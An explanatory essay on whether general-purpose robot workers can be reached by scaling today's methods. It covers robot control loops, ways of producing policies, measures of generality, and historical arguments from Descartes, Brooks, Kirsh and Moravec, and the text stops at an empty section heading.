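# From automatons to general-purpose robots: is there a simple path?

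## What separates an automaton from a general-purpose robot

A robot is a programmable machine that moves itself or other objects with motors. Millions of robots work in factories, where most weld, lift or place parts the same way all day at stations that engineers built around them. In the last few years, researchers have also trained robots that fold clothes or tidy a bedroom in homes that were not in their training data. Nobody has yet built a robot that could take over most of the physical work people do. Engineers and investors disagree about whether more skills, more data and larger models will be enough to build one, partly because "autonomous", "general" and "works" can each mean several things.

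### The control loop and the body

Any robot that reacts to its surroundings runs a loop. Sensors measure something, a computer chooses a movement, motors carry it out, and the sensors measure again after the movement has changed the surroundings. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) calls this the see-think-act cycle. Measuring again lets the robot correct its movements. If someone nudges a cup while an arm is reaching for it, an arm with a camera in the loop can follow the cup, but one that replays a stored path will miss it.

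Real machines run several such loops at once, at different speeds. In the textbook's example of a small drone, object detection processes about 30 camera images a second, the three-dimensional map updates about twice a second, and the planner produces a new path ten times a second. The flight controller corrects the motors around 200 times a second, using data from motion sensors that may report 1,000 times a second. A component that needs a second to produce an answer is fast enough to pick the next room to visit, but too slow to save a glass that is already slipping.

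A robot's body limits what it can do. A robot arm is a chain of rigid segments connected by joints. At each joint, a motor drives a gearbox and an encoder measures the angle. Each independent way the arm can move is called a degree of freedom. A rigid object in space has six, three for position and three for rotation, so an arm needs at least six joints to bring a tool to any position and angle within its reach. A seventh joint lets the elbow swing out of the way while the hand stays still. At the end of the arm is the end effector, the part that touches the work, such as a gripper, a welding torch, a screwdriver, or a hand whose fingers add more degrees of freedom. Roboticists call a particular body, with its joints, hands, sensors and limits, an embodiment. Software tuned for one embodiment seldom works unchanged on another, partly because the same joint angles put the end of a longer arm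 in a different place.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026), a set of definitions meant for legislators, describes three layers of robot control in terms of motions, actions and tasks. A motion is a single physical movement. An action is a sequence of motions that accomplishes something, such as reaching, closing the gripper and lifting to pick up an object. A task is a sequence of actions with a goal, such as stocking a shelf. Motion control carries out the motions, motion planning breaks actions into motions, and action planning breaks tasks into actions. For a traditional factory robot, a person does all the planning in advance. A robot that is told to "load the dishwasher" and works out which items to pick up and where each one goes handles all three layers. A skill, as roboticists usually use the word, belongs to the middle layer and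 is a repeatable piece of behaviour with a goal, such as grasping a cup or inserting a plug.

### Where a policy comes from

A robot's policy is the program or trained network that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) write the policy as π(a | o, l), which gives the probability of each possible movement a, given recent camera images o and an instruction l. The notation is the same whether an engineer wrote the policy by hand or a computer fitted it to data.

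Writing the robot's program by hand is the oldest method and still the most common in industry. An engineer stores a list of positions, speeds and tool commands, and the arm replays them, using feedback in the joints to stay on the path. The result is fast, precise and easy to inspect. It is also expensive, because everything the program does not measure has to stay where the programmer assumed it would be. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an industry analysis, estimates that fitting a unique welding line into an existing medium-sized car factory can cost four to six times as much as the robots. For standardised lines, the estimate is about 70% of the robots' price. The method fails in a disorderly kitchen. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, the programmer would need rules to extract the relevant features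 from camera images and more rules to convert those features into motor commands, often with some memory of what happened earlier.

A policy can also copy people. A demonstration records the sensor readings and movements at each instant while someone does the task, usually by driving the robot remotely (teleoperation). Engineers then train a network to output the recorded movements when it receives the recorded images. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) treats this as ordinary supervised learning, the same kind of problem as labelling photographs. It is called behaviour cloning and is the simplest form of imitation learning. Nobody has to express success as a number, and, as *LeRobot* (2026) points out, the robot does less risky exploring. A few demonstrations of a task can be enough when they are added to a larger collection. Gao and colleagues added 10 each for putting a carrot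 or a knife on a plate, and 50 each for turning a pot upright or putting a plate in a sink. However, recordings cover only the situations their makers encountered. A small error takes the gripper somewhere slightly unfamiliar, the network's next output is slightly worse, and the errors build on each other. Vision-language-action models, the networks behind most recent robot demonstrations, learn largely by imitation, often with some of the next method added.

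Reinforcement learning trains a robot with a score instead of demonstrations. The designer chooses a reward rₜ for each time step t, for instance 1 when the plug is in the socket and 0 otherwise, and the robot attempts the task repeatedly. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where the discount γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, so training favours policies that get the plug in sooner. Because the policy doesn't have to copy recorded movements, it can outperform any demonstrator. But the designer has to write a reward that useless behaviour can't earn, and early attempts are close to random, which wears out hardware and takes a long time. Much of this training therefore happens in simulation.

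### Two definitions and five measurements

An automaton is a machine whose builder or programmer has fixed its range of behaviour in advance. A general-purpose robot worker is a robot that can do most ordinary physical jobs with little human help, in places nobody has prepared for it. Both definitions apply however the robot's policy was produced, so a machine run by a network trained on ten thousand recordings of one weld is still an automaton.

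"Range" is hard to define because automatic machines also cope with variation, as Gammelli and colleagues note in separating automation from autonomy. But these machines mostly handle variation that their designers foresaw and stored a response for. A robot that Gammelli and colleagues would call autonomous meets combinations of circumstances that nobody could have listed. A usable test for an automaton is therefore whether its builder could have written down beforehand everything it would ever do.

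Being general, on the other hand, is a matter of degree, and it has at least five parts that people can measure separately.

A robot's range of tasks is the number of different jobs it can do without new engineering or training. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a household test suite, contains 90 basic tasks and combines them into longer chores. Such counts are meaningful only within one list, because there is no standard rule for whether putting a carrot on a plate and putting a knife on a plate are one task or two.

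Novelty is how much a test differs from the policy's training. *EBench* (2026) varies it in a controlled way by changing the background, the object or the wording of the instruction, and then all three together, using only textures, objects and phrasings held out of training. Gao and colleagues distinguish 22 kinds of change, including changes to the lighting, the friction of a surface and the robot arm.

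Success rate is the share of attempts that reach the goal. It should be reported with the number of trials, because a policy that works only 60% of the time will still succeed five times out of five in about one of every thirteen sets. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026) argues for also recording collisions and recoveries from failure, since success rate alone counts an attempt as a success even if the robot knocks over two cups before putting a third on the shelf.

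Speed is best compared with that of a person doing the same job. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of robot abilities as of early 2026, found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, though a robot that runs 20 hours a day makes up some of the difference. The last part, freedom from human help, means that nobody steps in to drive the robot, free a jammed gripper or reset the scene for another try. Such help is easier to leave out of a video than any of the other four parts.

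### Hard cases

Around 1774 the Swiss clockmaker Pierre Jaquet-Droz finished the Writer, a clockwork boy who dips a quill in ink and writes. The figure has some 6,000 metal parts, according to History of Information's *The Jacquet-Droz Automata*, and forty cams, the shaped discs that guide the pen. An operator can program it by setting a text of up to 40 characters on a toothed wheel, and the Linda Hall Library's *Pierre Jaquet-Droz* (2025) proposes it as perhaps the first computer. It could write more than 10^50 different texts, but that number is not evidence of generality. The Writer is still an automaton because every text is the same task. Its eyes follow the line of writing, as Jaquet Droz's *The Writer* describes, but they measure nothing, so if someone slid the paper away, the quill would keep moving across the desk.

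A welding arm in a car plant has a feedback loop, since it usually needs one to weld precisely enough. But it doesn't need to deal with surprises, because engineers designed the workspace together with the robot. It scores very high on success, speed and freedom from help, and close to zero on range and novelty. The hardware is fairly versatile, since the same arm can paint or stack boxes with a different tool and a new program. However, an engineer has to reprogram it for each new task, so it is fair to credit that versatility to the engineer.

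A dishwasher fits the definition of an automaton, though few people would call it a robot. It cleans plates of nearly any shape, in any kitchen, without help during the cycle, because hot water reaches everything inside. A person still does the harder work of scraping, loading and putting away. Epoch AI looked for robots that could do this remaining work. The most complete demonstration it found, by the humanoid maker Figure, included glasses, bowls and plates but no cutlery, and it found no robot that had cleaned a whole kitchen from start to finish. A machine's success rate therefore depends heavily on which steps the task includes.

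A robot vacuum works in homes its builder never saw and picks its own route around the furniture, so it has a little autonomy by the textbook's standard. But its behaviours (drive, turn, go around, return to the charger) could all be listed on one page, which makes it an automaton that handles unfamiliar places well but does only one job. People still buy such robots, and Epoch AI puts the market for cleaning and mowing robots at about $10 billion.

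A driverless car is neither an automaton nor a general-purpose robot. It isn't an automaton because nobody can list in advance everything that will happen on a city street. It isn't general-purpose because it does only one job, inside approved areas and sometimes with people monitoring it. The two definitions are the ends of a scale, and a capable specialised robot can remain between them permanently. Epoch AI observes that driving also tolerates larger errors than handling objects does. For example, a robot can be ten centimetres off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass.

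Some humanoid robots are partly controlled by people. In October 2024, Tesla showed its Optimus robots mingling with guests near Los Angeles. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024), employees elsewhere oversaw many of the robots' conversations and gestures, while the robots walked without outside control. Tesla had not advertised this, though Fortune (2025) reports that the voice from at least one robot admitted to human assistance. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes a humanoid finishing an obstacle race with two engineers holding up a safety frame and two more steering. Other companies are open about using human operators. 1X's home robot NEO can open a door unaided, but BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains that an employee in California takes over the controls for most real chores.

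A teleoperated robot may score very well on range and novelty, but those scores reflect the driver's abilities. The Foundation for American Innovation puts teleoperated robots in the same non-autonomous class as scripted ones. That is right about the planning, although the Optimus case shows that one machine can be autonomous in its legs but not in its hands. Teleoperation does provide evidence of what a robot's body could do with a better policy. The equipment is already fast. The Chinese maker Unitree claims a delay of about 80 milliseconds between a person's movement and its humanoid's copy, according to UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* (2026).

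### Why one high score says little about the others

The clearest evidence comes from trials on real hardware in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026). The trials tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. Given plain instructions, such as putting a doll in a basket or an eggplant on a plate, it succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. It succeeded in none of 20 when the instructions referred to objects indirectly, as the thing a child sleeps with or the ingredient for ratatouille, and in none of 20 when they required a comparison, such as finding the smallest object. Each task had only five trials, but the drop from 95% to zero is too large to be chance. The grasping had hardly changed, so the failure was in identifying the right object from the words.

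TiPToP, a rival system in the same trials, scored 80% on the plain instructions, 90% on the indirect ones and 95% on the comparisons. A ranking based only on simple pick-and-place would have put it below the system that failed every task in the other two groups. The researchers' own system, Pigey, scored 100% in all three groups, so the gap can be closed, at least on tasks this short.

Over 885 trials, Gao and colleagues changed four kitchen tasks in 55 ways and tested whether models that coped well with one kind of change also coped well with others. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always did, and 0 that there was no relation. The correlation averaged 0.84 among purely visual changes, such as a new sink colour or camera angle, but only 0.02 between different categories of change, such as a visual change and a reworded instruction. Even within the language category it was about zero,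 presumably because tolerating a synonym and knowing which object is orange are different abilities. The study covered only a handful of open models, which newer ones have since surpassed, so the exact values are not very reliable. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that generalising well is a single ability.

The same unevenness shows up in robots that companies have demonstrated or sold. The entries below come from Epoch AI's review.

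| Robot and job | Range | Novelty | Success | Speed against a person | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-1, folding napkins | one item | uniform napkins | 99.4% | about 60% | none in 24 hours |
| Figure humanoid, sorting packages | one job | no new package types shown | about 95% | about a quarter | not stated |
| Boston Dynamics Stretch, unloading boxes | one job | boxes of varying weight | over 99% | apparently faster | staff bring it to each container |
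| π0.5, tidying bedrooms | several chores | homes and items outside the training data | often fails at the first try | slow, with footage sped up as much as tenfold | not stated |

A robot's reliability seems to fall as its range of tasks and settings grows. A company whose robots fold only napkins can find every way the folding fails and raise its success rate. Each added chore or unfamiliar home brings failures that nobody has studied yet. Such trade-offs also make it hard to rank robots on a single scale. *A Survey* (2025), a review of how robots learn from simulators, defines five levels on which autonomy, task handling, adaptation to surroundings and social ability all rise together. A driverless car fits no single level, because it would rank near the top for autonomy and at the bottom for variety of tasks.

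### Five million machines

Fixed-program robots have meanwhile become widespread. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), counted a record five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years before. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. Another notice from the International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports a world average of 152 robots per 10,000 employees. South Korea has 1,066, or roughly one robot for every nine employees.

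Epoch AI notes that most of these machines follow scripted or teleoperated routines. Some are changing, and the federation credits machine vision and easier programming with opening up new applications. But the total largely reflects how often factories found it worthwhile to pay engineers to arrange a workplace around a robot arm, so a doubling doesn't show that the typical robot can do twice as many things. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, this is why automation has stayed concentrated in industries such as cars and electronics, which make very large numbers of very similar things.

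Machines intended for wider use are still much rarer than industrial robots. The Romanian outlet DCNews reports in *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* that the federation counted about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. That is one for every 86 industrial robots installed that year. Many buyers wanted the humanoids for recording training data and had no job for them to do.

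## The extrapolation argument and its earlier versions

A company that buys a humanoid to record training data is betting that enough recordings will turn such machines into workers. The bet rests on an extrapolation: robots became more capable as engineers gave them more skills, data and computing power, so more of the same should make them general-purpose. The philosopher René Descartes rejected a version of this argument in 1637, and roboticists defended two others in the 1980s and 1990s, long enough ago that we can check how those turned out.

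### What "simple" can mean

A simple path to a general-purpose robot worker could be one where researchers only have to apply known methods on a larger scale, without needing new ideas.

A simple path could also be one that needs no new hardware, because the arms, hands and sensors already on sale would be enough with a better policy. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took this view in *Rise of the Robots* (1999). He wrote that mechanisms adequate for manual work already existed, as industrial robots showed, and that only the artificial brain was missing.

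When investors call the path simple, they usually mean that it is quick or cheap, which doesn't follow from either of the other meanings. In October 1995, as Moravec recounts, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle called Navlab V crossed the United States and drove itself more than 95% of the time, with a system built around a laptop. Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the general public in 2020, 25 years and billions of dollars later. Engineers had also replaced much of the software with trained networks, so the last few percent needed new ideas as well as money. New ideas can also save money. For example, a new training method that runs on existing robot arms might save a great deal.

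### The six premises

The extrapolation argument needs all of the following to be true.

1. Today's machinery is of the right kind. Large networks trained on demonstrations and by trial and error can, in principle, produce the policy of a general-purpose robot worker.
2. More of some input buys more breadth. The input might be skills, data, model size or computing power, and breadth means new tasks and new places, as well as better scores on the old ones.
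3. That input can be had. Somebody can collect or generate enough of it at a price somebody will pay.
4. The gains extend to delicate contact and to reliability. A method that teaches a robot to pick up a cup also teaches it to thread a needle, and to keep succeeding all day. (Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who appears again below, argued in 2025 that today's training data leaves out touch, which delicate work depends on.)
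5. Existing bodies suffice.
6. Enough tasks add up to a job. A robot that can do each of the things a hotel cleaner does can also be the hotel cleaner.

If one premise fails, the simple path won't work, but general-purpose robots may still be possible. If existing hands are too fragile, engineers can build better ones. If recordings cost too much, researchers may find a way for robots to learn from fewer.

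Even someone who gives each of the six premises an 80% chance should give all six together only about 26%, if the premises are unrelated. Their estimate should probably be higher, because the premises are related. A method that learned quickly from little data, for example, would help with cost, contact and reliability at once.

The premise about the right kind of machinery is the hardest to test directly, because a method that is about to stall can look just like one that isn't. Older versions of the argument help here because their proponents all started from machinery that worked and had a definite idea of what to add.

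### Descartes and the number of cases

In *Discourse on the method*, Descartes imagined a machine built to look and act like a human being and gave two signs that would expose it. First, it could not arrange words to answer whatever people said to it. Second, it might do some things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, revealing that it worked from the arrangement of its parts and without understanding. He did not take skill at one task as evidence of understanding, since a clock keeps time better than people can.

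He called reason a universal instrument because people can use it in any situation. He thought a machine's organs, by contrast, needed a particular arrangement for each action, and that no machine could have enough organs to deal with everything that happens in life. He called this "morally" impossible, which at the time meant impossible in practice but not in logic.

The programmable computer removed part of this argument, because one processor can run any number of programs. But in a factory, each task now needs its own program instead of its own organ, and engineers must be paid to write it.

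Some made-up numbers show how fast the count can grow. Suppose housework involves 50 actions (wipe, pour, fold), 200 kinds of object, 20 states that an object can be in (wet, full, hot, cracked) and 30 settings. Multiplying them gives

50 × 200 × 20 × 30 = 6,000,000 cases.

But suppose the four factors are independent, meaning that whatever the robot learns about one of them stays correct whatever the others are. Then it can learn each action, object, state and setting once and combine them as needed, which takes only

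50 + 200 + 20 + 30 = 300 parts.

There are possibilities in between. The table assumes that the robot needs ten one-minute demonstrations of each thing it has to learn, and that a person records for 2,000 hours a year.

| How the factors interact | Things to learn | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 300 | 50 hours |
| Every pair of factors interacts | 23,100 | 3,850 hours, or about 2 working years |
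| Action, object and state all interact, but the setting makes no difference to them | 200,030 | about 33,000 hours, or 17 working years |
| All four interact | 6,000,000 | 1,000,000 hours, or 500 working years |

The difference in growth is even larger. A new object adds one part if the factors are independent, but 50 × 20 × 30 = 30,000 cases if they all interact.

Real housework is somewhere between these extremes, so neither 300 nor 6 million is a serious estimate. Pouring is much the same in most rooms, though not on a moving train. The state of an object often matters a great deal, since a full cup has to stay level and a wet glass needs a firmer grip than a dry one. Opening a jar has very little in common with opening a banana. But many of the 6 million combinations, such as folding a kettle, make no sense, and similar objects can share a method.

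People who expect extrapolation to work assume that a trained network will find the shared parts by itself, so that each new recording helps with thousands of cases nobody recorded. Sceptics suspect that the network mostly learns to handle cases similar to its recordings. Researchers can test this by changing factors one at a time and then together, as the EBench suite does with backgrounds, objects and instructions. If a policy keeps 90% of its success under each of three changes alone, and the changes are independent, it should keep about 73% under all three. A much lower result would mean that the factors interact.

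### Brooks's layers and Kirsh's reply

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed building robots roughly in the order evolution produced animals. He set out the case in a 1991 paper, "Intelligence without representation". His robots consisted of layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another made it head for distant places. A higher layer could suppress or replace signals in a lower one, but if the higher layer failed, the lower one kept working. The robot sensed its surroundings again whenever it needed information, and had no central map and made no plans.

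The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in the same volume of the same journal. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, first reconstructed the theory behind the robots, which he thought had real merit. He found five assumptions in it:

- Behaviour divides into separate skills, such as walking or collecting cans, each with its own sensing.
- Engineers can build even a complex creature gradually, by making the simple skills reliable and adding harder ones on top.
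- The surroundings contain enough information to steer nearly every skill, so the robot hardly ever needs an internal model.
- The robot has to sense only a small part of that information.
- The hardest problem is deciding which skill gets control at each moment.

Kirsh's example of a can-collecting robot shows how these work together. The layer that moves the hand is always ready to take over, and does so when the camera image stops moving and contains a streak of red. In the right surroundings, this works without the robot having any concept of a can.

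Kirsh agreed that this works when the robot can see what it needs to see and no move does lasting damage. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, a piece either fits or it doesn't, and placing one correctly never spoils a later move, so the player can get by without planning. But in a lot of ordinary work, the information that should determine the next movement isn't visible at the time. Someone making tea has to know how many guests there are, put out enough cups and arrange them on the tray so they don't break on the way to the parlour. Someone with a new pot has to rearrange the refrigerator to make room for it. Working alongside other people means predicting what they will do, and taking advice means translating it from another person's point of view.

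Kirsh's objection about learning is the most relevant to the extrapolation argument. A grasping layer tuned to red streaks and shiny circles does not help a robot pick up a coffee cup. The engineer can add a layer for cups, and then another for fly swatters, but this brings back Descartes's problem of needing a separate mechanism for each case. Kirsh considered storing a grasp for every shape, but saw that the right grasp also depends on hardness, smoothness and weight, so the table would become enormous. The alternative is for the robot to compute a few quantities that apply to any object, such as its centre of mass and the pairs of points where fingers can press against each other. In the housework example, such intermediate quantities could bring six million cases down towards 300.

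He also expected robots to have trouble recovering from failure. The same failure can need different fixes on different occasions, so a robot with a short list of fixes to try will often lack a suitable one. To do better, it needs some grasp of why its usual method works.

Both men turned out to be partly right. Brooks co-founded iRobot, whose Roomba vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002, works in much this style, and is one of the most successful robots ever made. But engineers did not get from there to a household servant by adding layers. Brooks himself moved on from insect-like robots in the 1990s and started on a humanoid called Cog, which was supposed to speak and to handle objects using its cameras. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who spent decades criticising artificial intelligence, reports in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) that Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum.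 The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who took part in the project, told him that it had been short of graduate students and that progress had only been slower than expected. Dreyfus was a hostile critic, and a single understaffed project can't settle much. But Brooks had doubts too, and wrote in 1997 that artificial systems might be completely missing something about how the parts of living things interact.

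The dispute was also less clear-cut than the titles suggest. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history that shares its title with Brooks's paper, quotes his complaint that critics had misread him. He had rejected traditional symbolic descriptions and explicit goals inside the machine, but had allowed partial models of the world. Kirsh thought any plausible household robot would need symbols at least some of the time, but he accepted that a system might have concepts without containing symbols an observer could pick out.

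That concession matters now because a vision-language-action model is such a candidate. Nobody wrote symbols into it, and it plainly has internal representations of some kind. It is still unclear whether these let the model do what Kirsh wanted from concepts, which was to recognise a property in new objects and combine it freely with others. In the trials described earlier, π0.5 could pick up a named object but not the smallest one, although "smallest" is a simple concept. Other systems could pick up the smallest object, so the weakness belongs to that model and its training, and may not extend to trained networks in general.

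### Moravec and computing power

Moravec thought that the missing input was computing power, and he tried to work out how much. His starting point was the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and it does something that robot vision programs also do. It detects edges and motion in about a million small patches of the image, about ten times a second. A well-written program needs at least 100 computer instructions for each detection. So matching the retina takes

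1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry. Scaling up by weight and rounding gives 100 million MIPS for a whole brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, added a check from chess. The Deep Blue computer, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS of chess calculation, about a thirtieth of a brain by this measure. That would fit if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The fraction is only a guess, though, so the check is weak.

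He derived four generations of "universal robots" from these figures. He gave dates for them in 1999 and revised the dates in *Robots, After All* (2003).

| Generation | Computing power, 1999 and 2003 versions | Expected ability | Date given in 1999 | Date given in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, like a lizard | 5,000, then 10,000 MIPS | almost any simple chore, if someone programs it | 2010 | 2020 |
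| Second, like a mouse | 100,000, then 300,000 MIPS | improves with practice | none | about 2033 |
| Third, like a monkey | 5 million, then 10 million MIPS | learns by imitation and by rehearsing in simulation | none | about 2043 |
| Fourth, like a human | 100 million, then 300 million MIPS | reasons and generalises | 2040 | about 2053 |

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected a thousandfold increase in computing power over the following decade to make reptile-like senses and movement possible, which points to an even earlier date, about 2001. The three forecasts don't describe exactly the same machine, but in the 12 years from 1991 to 2003, the expected date moved about 19 years later.

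Moravec's forecast about computers was very good, and few technical forecasts come as close after 24 years. He expected hardware equal to a brain to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, in late-1990s money. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for $1,600, which is less than $1,000 in 1997 money. The card does about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, or 80 million MIPS counting each operation as an instruction. The comparison is loose, because a graphics card is fast only when doing many similar calculations at once.

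The forecast about robots was much less accurate. Ordinary desktop computers reached the lizard's 10,000 MIPS in about 2005, but the lizard-like robot did not appear. Six years after the revised date, nobody sells a machine that can do almost any simple chore.

Moravec had also described how the market would lead to general-purpose robots. Vacuuming robots would earn money and attract competitors, who would build cleaners with arms for dusting and scrubbing, and then larger machines that could fetch things and take out the garbage. The vacuum cleaners arrived much as Moravec pictured them, low enough to fit under furniture and with a docking station that empties the dust. Then the process stopped for about twenty years. Tens of millions of sales paid for better maps and suction, which are of little use for grasping. The Chinese company Roborock started selling a vacuum cleaner with a small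 arm that picks up socks only in 2025.

Robots' abilities also arrived in a different order than predicted. First-generation robots were supposed to be dependable at simple chores but unable to adapt, and learning by imitation was supposed to come decades later. Today's robots learn by imitation and can follow instructions in ordinary language, but they still aren't dependable at simple chores.

The extrapolation went wrong because Moravec estimated the hardware that a very efficient program would need, but not how to write the program. The economist Robin Hanson questioned the link between hardware and research progress in the commentary that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published alongside the 1998 paper. If progress depends on the power of the typical researcher's computer, Hanson wrote, one could speed it up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and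 firing the rest. Moravec gave at least part of an answer in his 2003 article. He thought that research on mobile robots might well have gone faster on supercomputers, but that it would have been pointless, because a robot's computer replaces a driver who costs about $10 an hour and supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour.

Moravec was more perceptive about method. He noticed that the best programs for 1-MIPS computers were carefully written by hand, whereas at 100 MIPS, programs that adjusted themselves to examples did better. Programs for reading printed text had already changed in this way. He correctly expected learning of all kinds to matter more as computers grew more powerful. However, these programs needed examples, which were easy to get for reading but not for controlling robot hands. Computing power was probably always necessary, and was sufficient only where somebody also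 had the data.

Moravec also wrote down what would prove him wrong. If robots still lacked some human or animal skill after they had enough computing power to match a whole brain, he would conclude that brains have some fundamental ability that computers lack. By his estimate, which he called a risky extrapolation, the hardware has only just reached that point. So the clumsiness of today's robots doesn't refute him yet, although it would start to if it lasted another twenty years.

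### Moravec's paradox

Moravec is better known for what is now called Moravec's paradox than for his forecasts. In his 1988 book Mind Children, he wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Brooks and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made similar remarks around the same time.

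Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had to see, move, find food and escape for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make the circuits for these tasks extremely good. Written arithmetic is only a few thousand years old, and people do it with circuits that evolved for something else. He wrote that tens of billions of neurons process only about one digit a second this way, but that the same neurons rewired as calculators would outperform a 1-MIPS computer by a factor of a million. People are so good at picking up a cup that they don't notice how hard it is, and they take arithmetic for a sign of intelligence because they are bad at it.

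In 2003 he used the explanation to predict when robots would match humans. Brains as capable as a guppy's appeared about 200 million years after the first nervous systems, and robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. Humans came another 350 million years after the guppy-level brains. At the same rate, robots should need about 35 more years, which gives a date of about 2038. This assumes that evolution progressed steadily toward a single goal, and there's little reason to think it did.

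The paradox has held up well as a description. Programs can now do advanced mathematics, but no robot can be trusted to clean an unfamiliar kitchen. The details fit less well. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. He expected conversation to be among the last abilities computers would master, yet they now converse fluently and still have trouble with shoelaces. Recognising faces is also an ancient skill, and phones can do it. Folding a shirt, on the other hand, is a more recent skill than writing in many parts of the world, although it relies on very old abilities of the hand.

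The availability of data explains these exceptions better than evolution does. Billions of photographs, conversations and pages of text exist in digital form, but almost nobody has recorded what fingers feel while folding a shirt. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox mainly describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, since they ignore skills that are easy for both people and computers or hard for both.

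The strength of the extrapolation argument depends on why skilled movement is hard. If it is hard because evolution spent so long refining it, a robot's designers may have to rediscover a great deal of structure. If it is hard mainly because nobody has recorded enough of it, today's machinery may well be of the right kind, and the argument depends mostly on whether somebody can supply the recordings.

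### First steps and measured trends

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He had seen early programs prove theorems and play simple games, and he believed that building on them would lead to machines as capable as people.

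The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this way of thinking the first-step fallacy. An early success shows that a method works for the first step, but not that it will work for the last one or that the first step was in the right direction. Dreyfus reports that his brother, who worked at the RAND Corporation, joked that it was like crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards a flight to the moon.

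Dreyfus thought that AI researchers had made this mistake repeatedly. In the 1960s and early 1970s they wrote programs for "micro-worlds", artificial situations with only a few relevant features, and assumed that they could later extend the techniques to ordinary life. The extensions failed, he argued, because the hard part of ordinary life is knowing which facts matter, and in a micro-world the programmer has already decided that. He made the same complaint about Brooks's robots, which responded to a small, fixed set of features their sensors could pick up and so never had to work out what was relevant. Dreyfus thought that by going on to build Cog, Brooks was assuming that human intelligence is insect intelligence with more added.

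This objection shows that the inference is bad, but the conclusion could still be true. People who raised the objection sometimes forgot that. Bar-Hillel (1959), in *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, used the sentence "The box was in the pen", in which a translator has to know that a toy box fits inside a child's playpen and not inside a writing pen. He couldn't imagine a program that would get this right, but current language models routinely do. The mathematician Seymour Papert made fun of Dreyfus for a similar overreach. According to Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Dreyfus had argued that a computer-driven arm was unlikely to be quick enough for ping-pong, which robot arms now play against people.

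Defenders of extrapolation can also reply that a measured trend is better evidence than a first success. In the best case, chess, Moravec plotted programs' ratings and found that they rose steadily from about 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2,700 in 1997, a world champion's level. The average gain was about 46 points a year. Someone who knew that rate in 1957 could have predicted that programs would reach only about 1,300, a casual player's level, in Simon's ten years, and would reach world champion level in about four decades, as they did.

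But a trend supports a prediction only to the extent that there are reasons to expect it to continue. A record of monkeys climbing taller and taller trees would also show a measured trend, which would end at about 116 metres, the height of the tallest known tree. Extrapolation had two advantages in chess. The rating scale already ran from beginners to champions, so the target was on it from the start. Programmers also knew what was driving the improvement, mainly a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore, so they could ask whether it would go on.

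Robots have no such scale. A higher success rate at folding napkins doesn't show how close a robot is to being able to work as a hotel cleaner, and a robot can improve on one of the five measurements of generality without improving on the others. Moravec had an excellent trend for the input, computing power, but he assumed that the abilities of robots would keep pace with it. A scaling law, as researchers now use the term, is at least based on measurements of both input and performance, since it relates performance on a set of tasks to the amount of data, model size or computing used in training.

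## What more robot data buys

The second premise of the extrapolation argument is that more data, larger models or more computing power will make robots more broadly capable. Until about 2024, hardly anyone had enough robot data to test this. Since then, several companies have trained the same model on different amounts of data and counted how often the resulting robots finish their tasks. Most of them used vision-language-action models (VLAs), and knowing roughly how a VLA works makes the results easier to interpret.

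### From camera images to movements

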